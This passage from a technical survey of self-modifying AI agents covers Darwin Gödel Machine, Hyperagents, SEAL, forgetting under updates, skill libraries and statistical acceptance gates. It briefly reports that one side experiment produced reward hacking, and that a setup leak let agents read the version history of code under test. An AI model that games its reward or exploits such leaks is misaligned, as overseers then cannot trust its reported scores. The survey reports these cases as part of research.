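where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of its working offspring. Suppose that m is 0.50. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.40 and has none gets 0.27, so the system picks it almost three times as often.

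Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed.

| Design | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
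| Always edits the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, so a method that always edited the best agent would have skipped them. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. More repeats would be slow, since one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

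Many of the edits did serious damage. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. When the starting agent made every edit, the figure was 32.5%, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at changing code without breaking it. (A side experiment on hallucination also produced a case of reward hacking.)

The successful edits let the agent view files by line, replace short passages, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. Some of these edits also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, so most of its edits may have made up for weaknesses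 of o3-mini.

It is also unclear how much the diagnosis in each round contributes to an agent's improvement. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) cites a finding by Melcer and colleagues that optimizing prompts with deliberately wrong labels worked about as well as with correct ones. Melcer and colleagues attributed the gains to general-purpose instructions and to selecting the prompts that tested well. If the same is true of agents' code, selection may matter more than the diagnosis behind each edit.

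Both systems started from weak agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best agents exceeded 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. Stronger agents have less room to improve. In the comparison in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Live-SWE-agent, which writes its own tools while working on a task, went from 70.6% to 75.4%.

### Hyperagents: an editor that can edit itself

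The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its task and its self-editing both involve programming. An agent that gets better at writing poems doesn't get better at editing Python. The prompt used to propose improvements is also specific to programming, and the agent can't change it.

*Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised in November, removes this prompt. Zhang and colleagues use a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which may rewrite both agents. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up earlier results and the number of rounds left.

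The editable part includes both agents' prompts, tools, memory and error handling, as well as how often and in what order they call the model. The language model, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The tasks and the number of rounds are also fixed, partly to make runs comparable.

The system was tested in a single run on two tasks outside ordinary software repair. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. If the function rewards only height, the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. A good reward function gets it to jump, which requires rewarding it for crouching first.

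The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
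| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The first row makes the gain in paper review look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't answer in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. About half of the papers in the system's own records were accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing AI reviewer built by people, which scored 0.630, is a more meaningful comparison.

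The same problem affects the ablations, the versions of the system with a part removed. Bad judgment alone would hardly get every one of a hundred yes-or-no questions wrong, so a median of 0.0 suggests that most runs with a fixed meta agent, or without an archive, never learned to answer in the right format. That is a real failure after 100 rounds, but it is little evidence of whether a self-editing meta agent is better at the harder work of judging papers. Robot reward design is a cleaner comparison, and there too the full system did significantly better than either ablation.

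Its advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine with a hand-adapted prompt was not statistically significant on either task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the meta agent can replace this human tuning than that it can improve on it. The robot score of 0.372 is only slightly above the 0.348 from rewarding height directly, although the evolved agents almost always got the robot to jump.

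On coding, Hyperagents did about as well as its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, compared with a rise from 0.142 to 0.307 for the earlier system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a later security study, found a leak in the setup for tests of this kind that let the agent read the version history of the code it was working on. The study reports that Zhang and colleagues confirmed the leak, though the older models in their experiments may not have exploited it. In the same study, attempts to run Hyperagents with several open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken patches.

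### Checklists, records and an over-correction

In paper review, the early edits changed the task agent's tone. In generation 39, the meta agent told it to be a "rigorous" reviewer, which proved unreliable. By generation 54, the meta agent had recorded that structured procedures work better than instructions about attitude, and it now required the task agent to go through a checklist of weaknesses and then apply fixed rules to reach a decision. In robot reward design, the most useful edit, in generation 8, added a list of the variables that exist in the simulator. Many earlier reward functions had failed because they used variables that the model had made up.

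Other edits gave the meta agent code that records every generation's score and calculates whether recent scores are rising. They also added a file of notes on what had worked, and a check that raises a warning when the task agent gives nearly everything the same verdict. In one case the task agent was accepting 99% of papers, with an accuracy of 49%. After the warning and a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. Zhang and colleagues credit such additions for the evolved meta agents' later success on a new task.

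The notes also record an edit that made an existing ability worse. Generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer so far but rejected too many good papers. Generation 64 was more balanced. Generation 65 added instructions to be "critical yet fair" and to "recognize strong work", and in the next results the reviewer accepted almost everything. The following counts assume a set of 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, which fits all the percentages in the notes.

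| Generation | Accepted papers judged correctly | Rejected papers judged correctly | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 19 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 63 |
| 64 | 32 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 61 |
| 66 | 48 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 52 |

Between generations 64 and 66, the reviewer lost nearly all of its ability to spot weak papers, but its overall accuracy fell by only nine points. It judged 25 fewer rejected papers correctly and 16 more accepted papers correctly, so the gain offset most of the loss. A rule based only on overall accuracy would have missed how much the reviewer had changed.

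The meta agent attributed the reviewer's leniency to the new wording, so it wrote explicit grounds for rejection and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers by default. Generations 55 and 64 were still in the archive, so later edits could also start from them. Without an archive, the next edit would have had to start from the lenient reviewer.

The notes can be wrong, though. One summary lists generation 64 as rejecting 53% of papers, but according to the other figures it accepted 53%. The loop tests the agents that result from such notes but doesn't test the notes separately. *MetaShare* (2026) criticizes the archive for scoring each agent as a whole rather than each change, and for passing notes about a failed change only to that agent's descendants. Another branch can therefore try the same change and fail again.

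### How far the editing reaches in practice

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let Hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the system soon wrote rules that gave a bonus to agents with few offspring, a standard way to balance promising options against untried ones. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the rule the researchers designed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

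A system that is allowed to edit its meta agent, or improver, may not do so. In Combat, a test from *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), Hyperagents could modify all of its code, but none of the changes it kept affected the meta agent. Variants of another design, HyperDSH, explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, and between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes they kept affected it. The best variant still scored lower than Hyperagents, at 1.326 compared with 1.433. More editing of the improver did not go with a better result here, but this doesn't show that such editing is useless, because HyperDSH was refining a different harness.

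*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a firmer boundary between what can be edited and what can't. The meta agent's prompt and procedure are editable, but every change is tested by a separate kernel that is not. The meta agent must predict which tasks an edit will fix, and it gets fewer turns if its predictions keep failing. The kernel also holds back any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 until a person reviews it.

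## How an update overwrites earlier abilities

In the *Hyperagents* runs, an edit that told the paper reviewer to recognize strong work left it almost unable to reject weak papers. Training a model or adding to its memory or skill library can do the same kind of damage. The cause is easiest to see in the weights, because even a model with only two weights shows the effect.

### One training step, worked through

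For example, a model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input and adds the results. Its weights start at (1, 0). Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. The model outputs 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so it already solves A.

Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. The model outputs 1 here too, so its error is 1. Training reduces half the squared error, and the gradient of that quantity is the error times the input, which is (1, 1). A step of size 0.5 subtracts half the gradient:

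w = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The model now correctly outputs 0 on B, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights w = (1, −1) would have handled both tasks, giving 1 on A and 0 on B. But the error on B doesn't determine which weight to change, so the training rule changed both equally, including the one that A depends on.

The damage to A is the step size times the error on B times the overlap between the two inputs. The overlap is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the damage is 0.5. If the inputs had no overlap, training on B would not affect A. A language model has billions of weights, but its abilities share many of them. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect as "catastrophic interference" in 1989, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

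One remedy is to keep training on A. After one more step on A and another on B, the output on A is 0.625, and each further pair of steps removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, −1). Another remedy is to remove the part of each update that would affect A. Removing the direction of A's input from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and steps in that direction lead straight to (1, −1). Both remedies require knowing what to protect, and nobody can list everything a language model can do.

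### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a short passage and prompts it to list the passage's implications. The model is fine-tuned on this list, called a self-edit, and then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

An outer loop teaches the model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better self-edits. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages. For each list, the system fine-tunes three separate copies of the model to reduce noise. It keeps the list that led to the best answers for each passage, then trains the model to write lists like the ones it kept. One round takes 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds and then tested the model on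 new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

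Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, while training on restatements of its content helped considerably. The outer loop added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 when the model learned 200 at once. SEAL beat GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, by less than a point on single passages.

In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It picked the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and whether to add variations such as rotated or flipped examples. After the outer loop, its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 trials (72.5%), compared with 20% before. The researchers had picked the eight puzzles used in these trials because each was known to be solvable with good settings.

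To test what happens when one self-edit follows another, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on the earlier passages. Over eight updates, accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. The outer loop had rewarded each self-edit only for answers about its own passage, so damaging older knowledge did not lower the reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing such damage in the reward, or limiting updates to directions that preserve earlier knowledge, as in the two-weight example.

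Another proposal is to split the roles, so that a separate teacher writes the self-edits and earns rewards when the student improves. Updating the student could then no longer damage the teacher's ability to write self-edits, but the student would still forget what it had learned earlier.

In a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote both its training data and the instructions for producing that data. Accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instructions written by people, and the model's instructions soon became very similar to one another. Showing the model an archive of its best and worst earlier instructions raised the scores but could also speed up this loss of variety.

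### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

SEAL changes its weights by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on given examples. The same method made Wei and colleagues' student model worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of bugs. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025, revised June 2026), Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven kinds of questions about images, one after another. ScienceQA came first, and PathVQA, which uses medical images, came near the end. The model didn't train on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test.

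| Score, in percent | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, best during the sequence | 90.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| ScienceQA, after all seven tasks | – | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| PathVQA, after all seven tasks | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, after all seven tasks | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |

Scores on the seven tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below their best under supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below under reinforcement learning. But the model trained with reinforcement learning also learned much less on PathVQA, and a model that changes less has less opportunity to forget. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of the difference. Reinforcement learning didn't always protect general knowledge. With ReMax, another method that Lai and colleagues tried, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 35.4%.

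Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a fairer comparison by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing forgetting between those that had learned the new task equally well. Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, whether the new task was math, science questions, tool use or a simulated robot task.

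Their explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives the acceptable answer X 60% of the time, the equally acceptable Y 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. It removes the wrong one and leaves X and Y in proportion, at 75% and 25%, so only 20% of the probability moves. If the model is instead trained on supervised examples that all happen to use Y, it ends up giving Y every time, which moves 80% of the probability for the same 100% score.

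Shenfeld and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀(y) is the old model's probability of answer y and p(y) is the new model's, then

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln[p₀(y)/p(y)]

averaged over prompts from the new task. In a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. In language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide, at 34% to 58% in the small network depending on the measure.

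Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the distance a network moves, measured by KL divergence, matters more than the training method. In the digit task, they could work out which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A secondary system that writes training examples could therefore limit forgetting by choosing, among correct answers, those the student was already likely to give. The KL divergence can be measured without any data from the old tasks, so it is a useful warning sign. However, it doesn't show which abilities have suffered, and the researchers don't know why a large shift on one task disrupts others.

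Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. With their reinforcement method, a question whose answers all earn the same reward causes no update, whereas supervised training pushes the model toward the given answer even when the question is far too hard for it or already mastered. This could work alongside the effect described by Shenfeld and colleagues, who have evidence against a third explanation, that the protection comes from training the model away from wrong answers. In their work, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning.

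### When generated data replace real data

Even without a new task, a model can lose abilities when it is trained repeatedly on text that earlier versions of it wrote. This is called model collapse, and the model loses rare cases first.

Suppose a rare case makes up 1% of the data, and each new model trains only on 100 examples generated by the previous model. The chance that none of the 100 contains the rare case is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a case that makes up 10% of the data, the chance is below 0.003%. Once a batch lacks the rare case, the next model has no examples to learn it from, and neither do later models.

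Pu and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues in which generated data replaced real data and rare patterns disappeared. They add that a secondary system that looks for weaknesses in the same narrowed data can't detect that the primary system now fails on the missing cases, because it has no examples of them.

The standard remedy, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), is to keep the real data and add the generated data to it. In the example, the pool would keep all 100 original items, including the one rare case. The rare case's share may shrink as generated items are added, but it can't reach zero, and on average it stays at 1%. This largely prevents collapse, though mistakes in the generated data can still build up. It also doesn't help loops that have no real data to keep, such as R-Zero.

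### Frozen weights don't prevent it

If training damages the weights, an obvious precaution is to edit only the harness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, keeping its weights fixed. The agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, each block from a single group, such as questions about one database. Nobody told the agent when the group changed. After every block, the researchers retested it on all the groups.

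The four streams differed in what changed. In the first, only the subject changed, from one database to the next. In the second, the tools stayed the same but the right way to respond changed. The third moved between unrelated settings, from simulated science experiments to tool use to databases. The fourth combined all three kinds of change.

The comparison covers three ways of improving the harness. ReasoningBank stores a short lesson after each task and retrieves the most similar one for the next. GEPA rewrites a section of strategy advice in the agent's prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the controlling code. The figures are percentage-point changes from the starting agent, averaged over the four streams.

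| Method | Gain on a group right after practicing it | Loss from practicing other groups | Gain on all groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods left the agent better overall. With GEPA, it learned the most but also lost the most, because every task uses the same section of advice. After the first block of the database stream, its accuracy on the first database was 7.5 points above its starting level. This fell to 3.5 points above after the second block and 2.0 points below after the third. Over the same period, the first block's rules fell from 100% to 40.2% of the advice. In the combined stream, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters. The agent had gained 4.0 points on one of those databases but lost this gain by the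 end.

The worst losses came when similar requests needed opposite responses. In one group of tasks, the user left out a necessary detail and the agent had to ask for it. In the next, the user supplied everything, and the agent lost credit for asking. Practice on the first group raised GEPA's accuracy there by 15.5 points, and the agent came to ask for the missing detail on 29.8% of those tasks. During practice on the second group, GEPA rewrote its advice to tell the agent to act at once. The agent then asked on only 11.2% of the first group's tasks, and 2.5 points of the accuracy gain remained. The advice "Ask if a detail is missing, otherwise act" would have suited both groups, much as (1, −1) suited both tasks in the two-weight model.

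An edit can also worsen performance on tasks the agent has not yet seen. After two blocks of database tasks, GEPA's advice to the agent was to explore before answering. The agent then scored 6.8 points lower than at the start on requests with missing details, because it looked things up when it should have asked the user.

Alternating between the tasks solved the problem for the two-weight model, but it may not work as well for prompts. When Chen and colleagues mixed the four groups of the combined stream together, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as the groups kept competing for space in the advice. On the stream of unrelated settings, however, GEPA added new sections while keeping all six of its sections on science experiments word for word, and the agent forgot nothing. GEPA wasn't instructed to do this, and it didn't do it in the combined stream.

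Changing shared code carries the same risk. Suppose an editor notices that long outputs use up the agent's budget, and changes the harness to show only the last 100 lines of any output. That might help with most bugs but make it impossible to fix one whose cause appears in the first line. Meta-Harness protected against this partly by keeping an edit only if it raised the score on the current tasks. This rule rejected at least half of the edits on two of the streams, and without it the losses there were much larger.

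### Memories and skills that get in each other's way

ReasoningBank leaves its old lessons unchanged, but they don't help if the agent retrieves the wrong one. When the groups came from unrelated settings, ReasoningBank always found a lesson from the right group once it had stored some, and the agent forgot nothing. With the two groups of conflicting requests, it failed to find one from the right group about half the time. By the end, the agent was retrieving a lesson from the other group on 52% of the tasks with a missing detail, and a gain of 12.5 points had fallen to 4.5.

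ReasoningBank picks a lesson by scoring how similar the wording of requests is, up to a maximum of 1. A request's closest match scored about 0.84 whether it came from the same group or the other one, so no cutoff could separate the two groups. The important difference was whether a detail was missing, which barely affected the overall wording.

Many agents also keep a library of skills, which are written procedures with supporting files that the agent can load when needed. Editing a skill can damage it directly. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), one skill contained a method for calculating bonuses across income tiers, with upper and lower limits. A later edit fixed a failure but weakened that calculation. Other edits were individually correct but too narrow. After many of them, the skill had 50 rules and 2,930 words, and some rules referred to specific spreadsheet cells.

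Adding skills to a library can also make agents perform worse, even when every skill works. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) kept the relevant skills installed and added irrelevant ones. As the library grew, agents loaded fewer skills or none, and the share of tasks they solved within three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. The same models could still pick out 73.9% of the relevant skills when that was their only task, but they often didn't look for them while working on something else.

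Studies disagree about how large a skill library can grow before performance declines. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change after that. The usual failure was again that the agent loaded no skill at all. A test by Li, which the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reproduces, found few errors at that size. The agent chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy moved the decline to larger libraries.

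Size may not be the main cause in every case. In *SkillOps* (2026), most methods lost little as the library grew, as long as the share of faulty skills stayed at one half. The model that writes the skills matters too. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, built a large collection of narrow skills and rarely reused them, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex built a smaller collection and used it more. A secondary system that adds a skill after every failure can therefore make the library worse, even if each addition looked useful. To catch this, it would have to test the whole library, because the effects of single skills don't add up to their combined effect (*What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, 2026).

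### What an average leaves out

Suppose that an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks before an update and 66 after it. The total rose by six, but that leaves open what happened to each task. One possibility is this:

| | Solved after | Failed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved before** | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| **Failed before** | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

After the update, the agent succeeds at 14 tasks it used to fail, but fails eight it used to complete, which is more than one in eight of the tasks that used to work. Six gains and no regressions would give the same total, but would be much better for someone who relies on the agent for one of those eight tasks. The difference is even more serious if one of the eight was a safety check.

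The same six-point rise is also much stronger evidence that the update helped at all if nothing has regressed. If an update had no real effect, each changed result would be about as likely to be a loss as a gain. At least 14 gains among 22 changes would then come up about 14% of the time, and six gains out of six less than 2% of the time.

*EvoLink-Bench* (2026) found similarly uneven results in real agents. It compared agents that could update themselves with frozen versions of the same agents on 24 long streams of related tasks. Updates raised one agent's average score by 3.46 points, but with application tasks excluded, its average fell by 1.68 points. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained 28.10 points on application tasks, but its self-updating version did better than the frozen one on only 10 of the 24 streams, equally well on six and worse on eight.

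Language models vary from run to run, so an agent can fail a task it solved earlier without having changed. Comparing a single run from before an update with one from after it is therefore not enough to count regressions. Chen and colleagues ran every test task eight times for each version of the harness. An agent that solves a task in seven of eight runs before an update and two of eight after it has probably become worse at that task, while a drop from five to four is most likely noise. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay required each new version to solve every problem that earlier versions had solved, rather than relying on averages.

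## Tests that decide whether a change is kept

A system can test each update and discard the harmful ones, since it can't always tell in advance which updates will damage it. The strictest acceptance tests allow no regressions. Looser ones allow a limited loss, or require only that the average score improve. Strict tests protect more old abilities, but they take longer and reject more useful changes.

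### A solver that may forget nothing

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that invents its own tasks and learns them one at a time. In each round, it searches for a new task paired with a change to the solver. The old solver must fail the new task, and the changed solver must solve both the new task and every task learned so far. The program keeps the first pair that meets these conditions, adds the task to its list and starts again.

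Schmidhuber calls the check on these conditions the correctness demonstration, and it can take more time than any other step. The simplest method is to rerun every old task, but the list of tasks keeps growing. A formal proof that the old tasks remain solvable would avoid the reruns, but such proofs are hard to find. A more practical method is to record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that use a changed part.

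Suppose the solver has learned 100 tasks. Changing a weight that 90 of them use requires 90 retests, while changing one that three of them use requires three. Testing time counts as search time, and the program keeps the first pair that passes, so it usually keeps a change that needs few retests. It therefore tends to leave old skills unchanged, even though no rule requires it to keep them separate.

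Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried this with a small neural network that moves a viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks, of which 67 were new skills and the rest simplified the network or made its existing skills more efficient. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. The search tried changing between one and fifteen weights at a time, but the changes that produced a new skill altered only 2.9 weights on average.

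The network set all of these tasks itself, so the experiment is evidence that it kept its skills, but not that they were useful. Schmidhuber also expects new tasks to become harder to find as the list of protected ones grows. The rule needs tasks that the program can repeat exactly. In a changing environment, the program instead replays the recorded inputs and checks that the solver takes the same actions as before, so a solver that had found a better way to reach the same goal would fail.

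Schmidhuber therefore proposed less strict versions. One adds up the resources, such as time and memory, used on all the tasks so far, and counts a failed task at the maximum. It accepts any change that lowers the total by at least a set amount, so the solver may lose an old skill if it gains enough elsewhere. Another version accepts a change if the program can show that the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a fixed threshold. That suits language models better, since their results vary from run to run, but estimating a small probability takes many runs.

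### An allowance for forgetting

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds an acceptance test to SEAL, the system in which a model writes its own training data. Training on each new passage produces a small set of extra weights. Before merging them into the model, the system uses questions about earlier passages to measure how much the update would make the model forget. It accepts the whole update if the forgetting is within a set limit. If not, it scales the update down to the largest fraction that stays within the limit, trying fractions as small as one tenth. If none does, it rejects the update.

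Hoy and Celik compared three measures of forgetting. The first is the drop in the share of questions the model answers correctly. The second is the loss of confidence, measured in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A loss of 0.08 bits means that the model assigns about 5% less probability to each token of its own answers. The third is the KL divergence from the original model, which Shenfeld and colleagues had found to predict forgetting.

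Each gate ran 12 times on sequences of eight passages. The paper reports the sum of the gains on the eight passages, while the table gives the average, so the paper's best result of +0.397 corresponds to a gain of about five percentage points per passage. The last three columns count updates, excluding the first in each run, which the gate doesn't check.

| Measure and budget | Average gain, in points | Accepted whole | Scaled down | Rejected |
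|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 10% | 4.1 | 51 | 33 | 0 |
| Correct answers, 7% | 5.0 | 43 | 41 | 0 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | 2.7 | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits | 1.8 | 23 | 59 | 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | 1.9 | 60 | 15 | 9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | −2.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 |

With the strictest KL budget, the model ended up worse than if it had never been updated. Yet its total distance from the original model was 1.46 bits per token, close to the 1.39 bits under the best gate. Limiting how far a model moves from the original therefore doesn't ensure that the changes improve it.

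The ranking of the gates is uncertain, because the standard error on a single passage was between 5 and 10 points. Hoy and Celik don't report a run without a gate, so their results don't show how much forgetting the gates prevented. The questions covered only earlier passages from the same run, so the gate based on correct answers could have accepted an update that ruined the model's arithmetic.

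### Checking skills before the agent can use them

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied an acceptance test to skill libraries. An agent practiced on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work, and wrote new skills after each round. When it kept every skill, its score rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, with 179 skills. When it tested skills before keeping them, its score rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills.

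A new skill enters the agent's prompt only if it passes two gates. The first gate examines the skill alone. It checks the format, compares the agent's results with and without the skill on 14 separate tasks, and uses a language model to check for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The second gate checks for conflicts between skills. Starting from an empty set, it repeatedly adds the skill that raises the joint score most, and stops when no remaining skill raises it.

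Removing the second gate lowered the final score from 72% to 64%, even though every skill had passed the first gate. Trying out skills on the 14 tasks caught more harm than having the language model review them, since removing the comparison on those tasks lowered the score to 62%, while removing the review lowered it only to 68%.

These scores come from the tasks the agent practiced on. On 25 tasks not used to write or choose skills, the accepted skills raised the score from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. On another benchmark, where each answer is a single shell command, the agent scored 69.0% with the tested skills and 65.5% with the untested ones. Testing the skills therefore added only 3.5 points on this benchmark, compared with 22 points on the practice tasks.

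Some gates tolerate a small loss. *SkillGLoW* (2026) accepts a revised library if its score is at most 0.02 below that of the current library or of the agent without skills, whichever is higher. This keeps measurement noise from blocking good revisions, but a library could lose 0.02 each round until it was hardly better than having no skills. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied a similar slow decline in medical software in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". The loosest rules surveyed in *Dynamic Agent Skills* admit a skill first and judge it by later use. They take little effort to apply, but a harmful skill can do damage before there is enough evidence to remove it.

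### Twenty worthless changes

A useless change can also pass a test by luck. If a system tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Many systems keep any change that raises the score, which gives a worthless change much more than a 5% chance of being kept. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models by repeatedly rewriting their prompts and scoring every rewrite on the same 40 math problems. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run. A check on 120 new problems found that 72% to 100% of the accepted rewrites brought no improvement, and the smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it began.

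One remedy is to set an error budget for the whole run. The first change is allowed a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of these chances, which stays below 5% however many changes the system tries.

However, the tests soon become very hard to pass. By the tenth, a worthless change has only about a 0.005% chance of passing, and a modest real improvement will rarely produce enough evidence to pass. A slower schedule divides 5% by k(k + 1) for the kth test, giving 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These chances also add up to no more than 5%, but the tenth is 0.045%, about nine times as high as with halving.

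### What the statistical gates guarantee

PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It treats each remaining problem as a bet on the new version. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has each time, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The gate accepts the change if the money reaches 20 units. If the new version is no better than the old one, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

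Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the total past 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one early loss, it takes ten wins. The gate can check the total after every problem and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false acceptance above 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

ZayxShawn then planted one real improvement among noisy proposals. PACE accepted only that improvement in all five runs. The simpler rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE here, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring proper evidence rather than from the betting scheme. With a smaller planted improvement, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while the simpler rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

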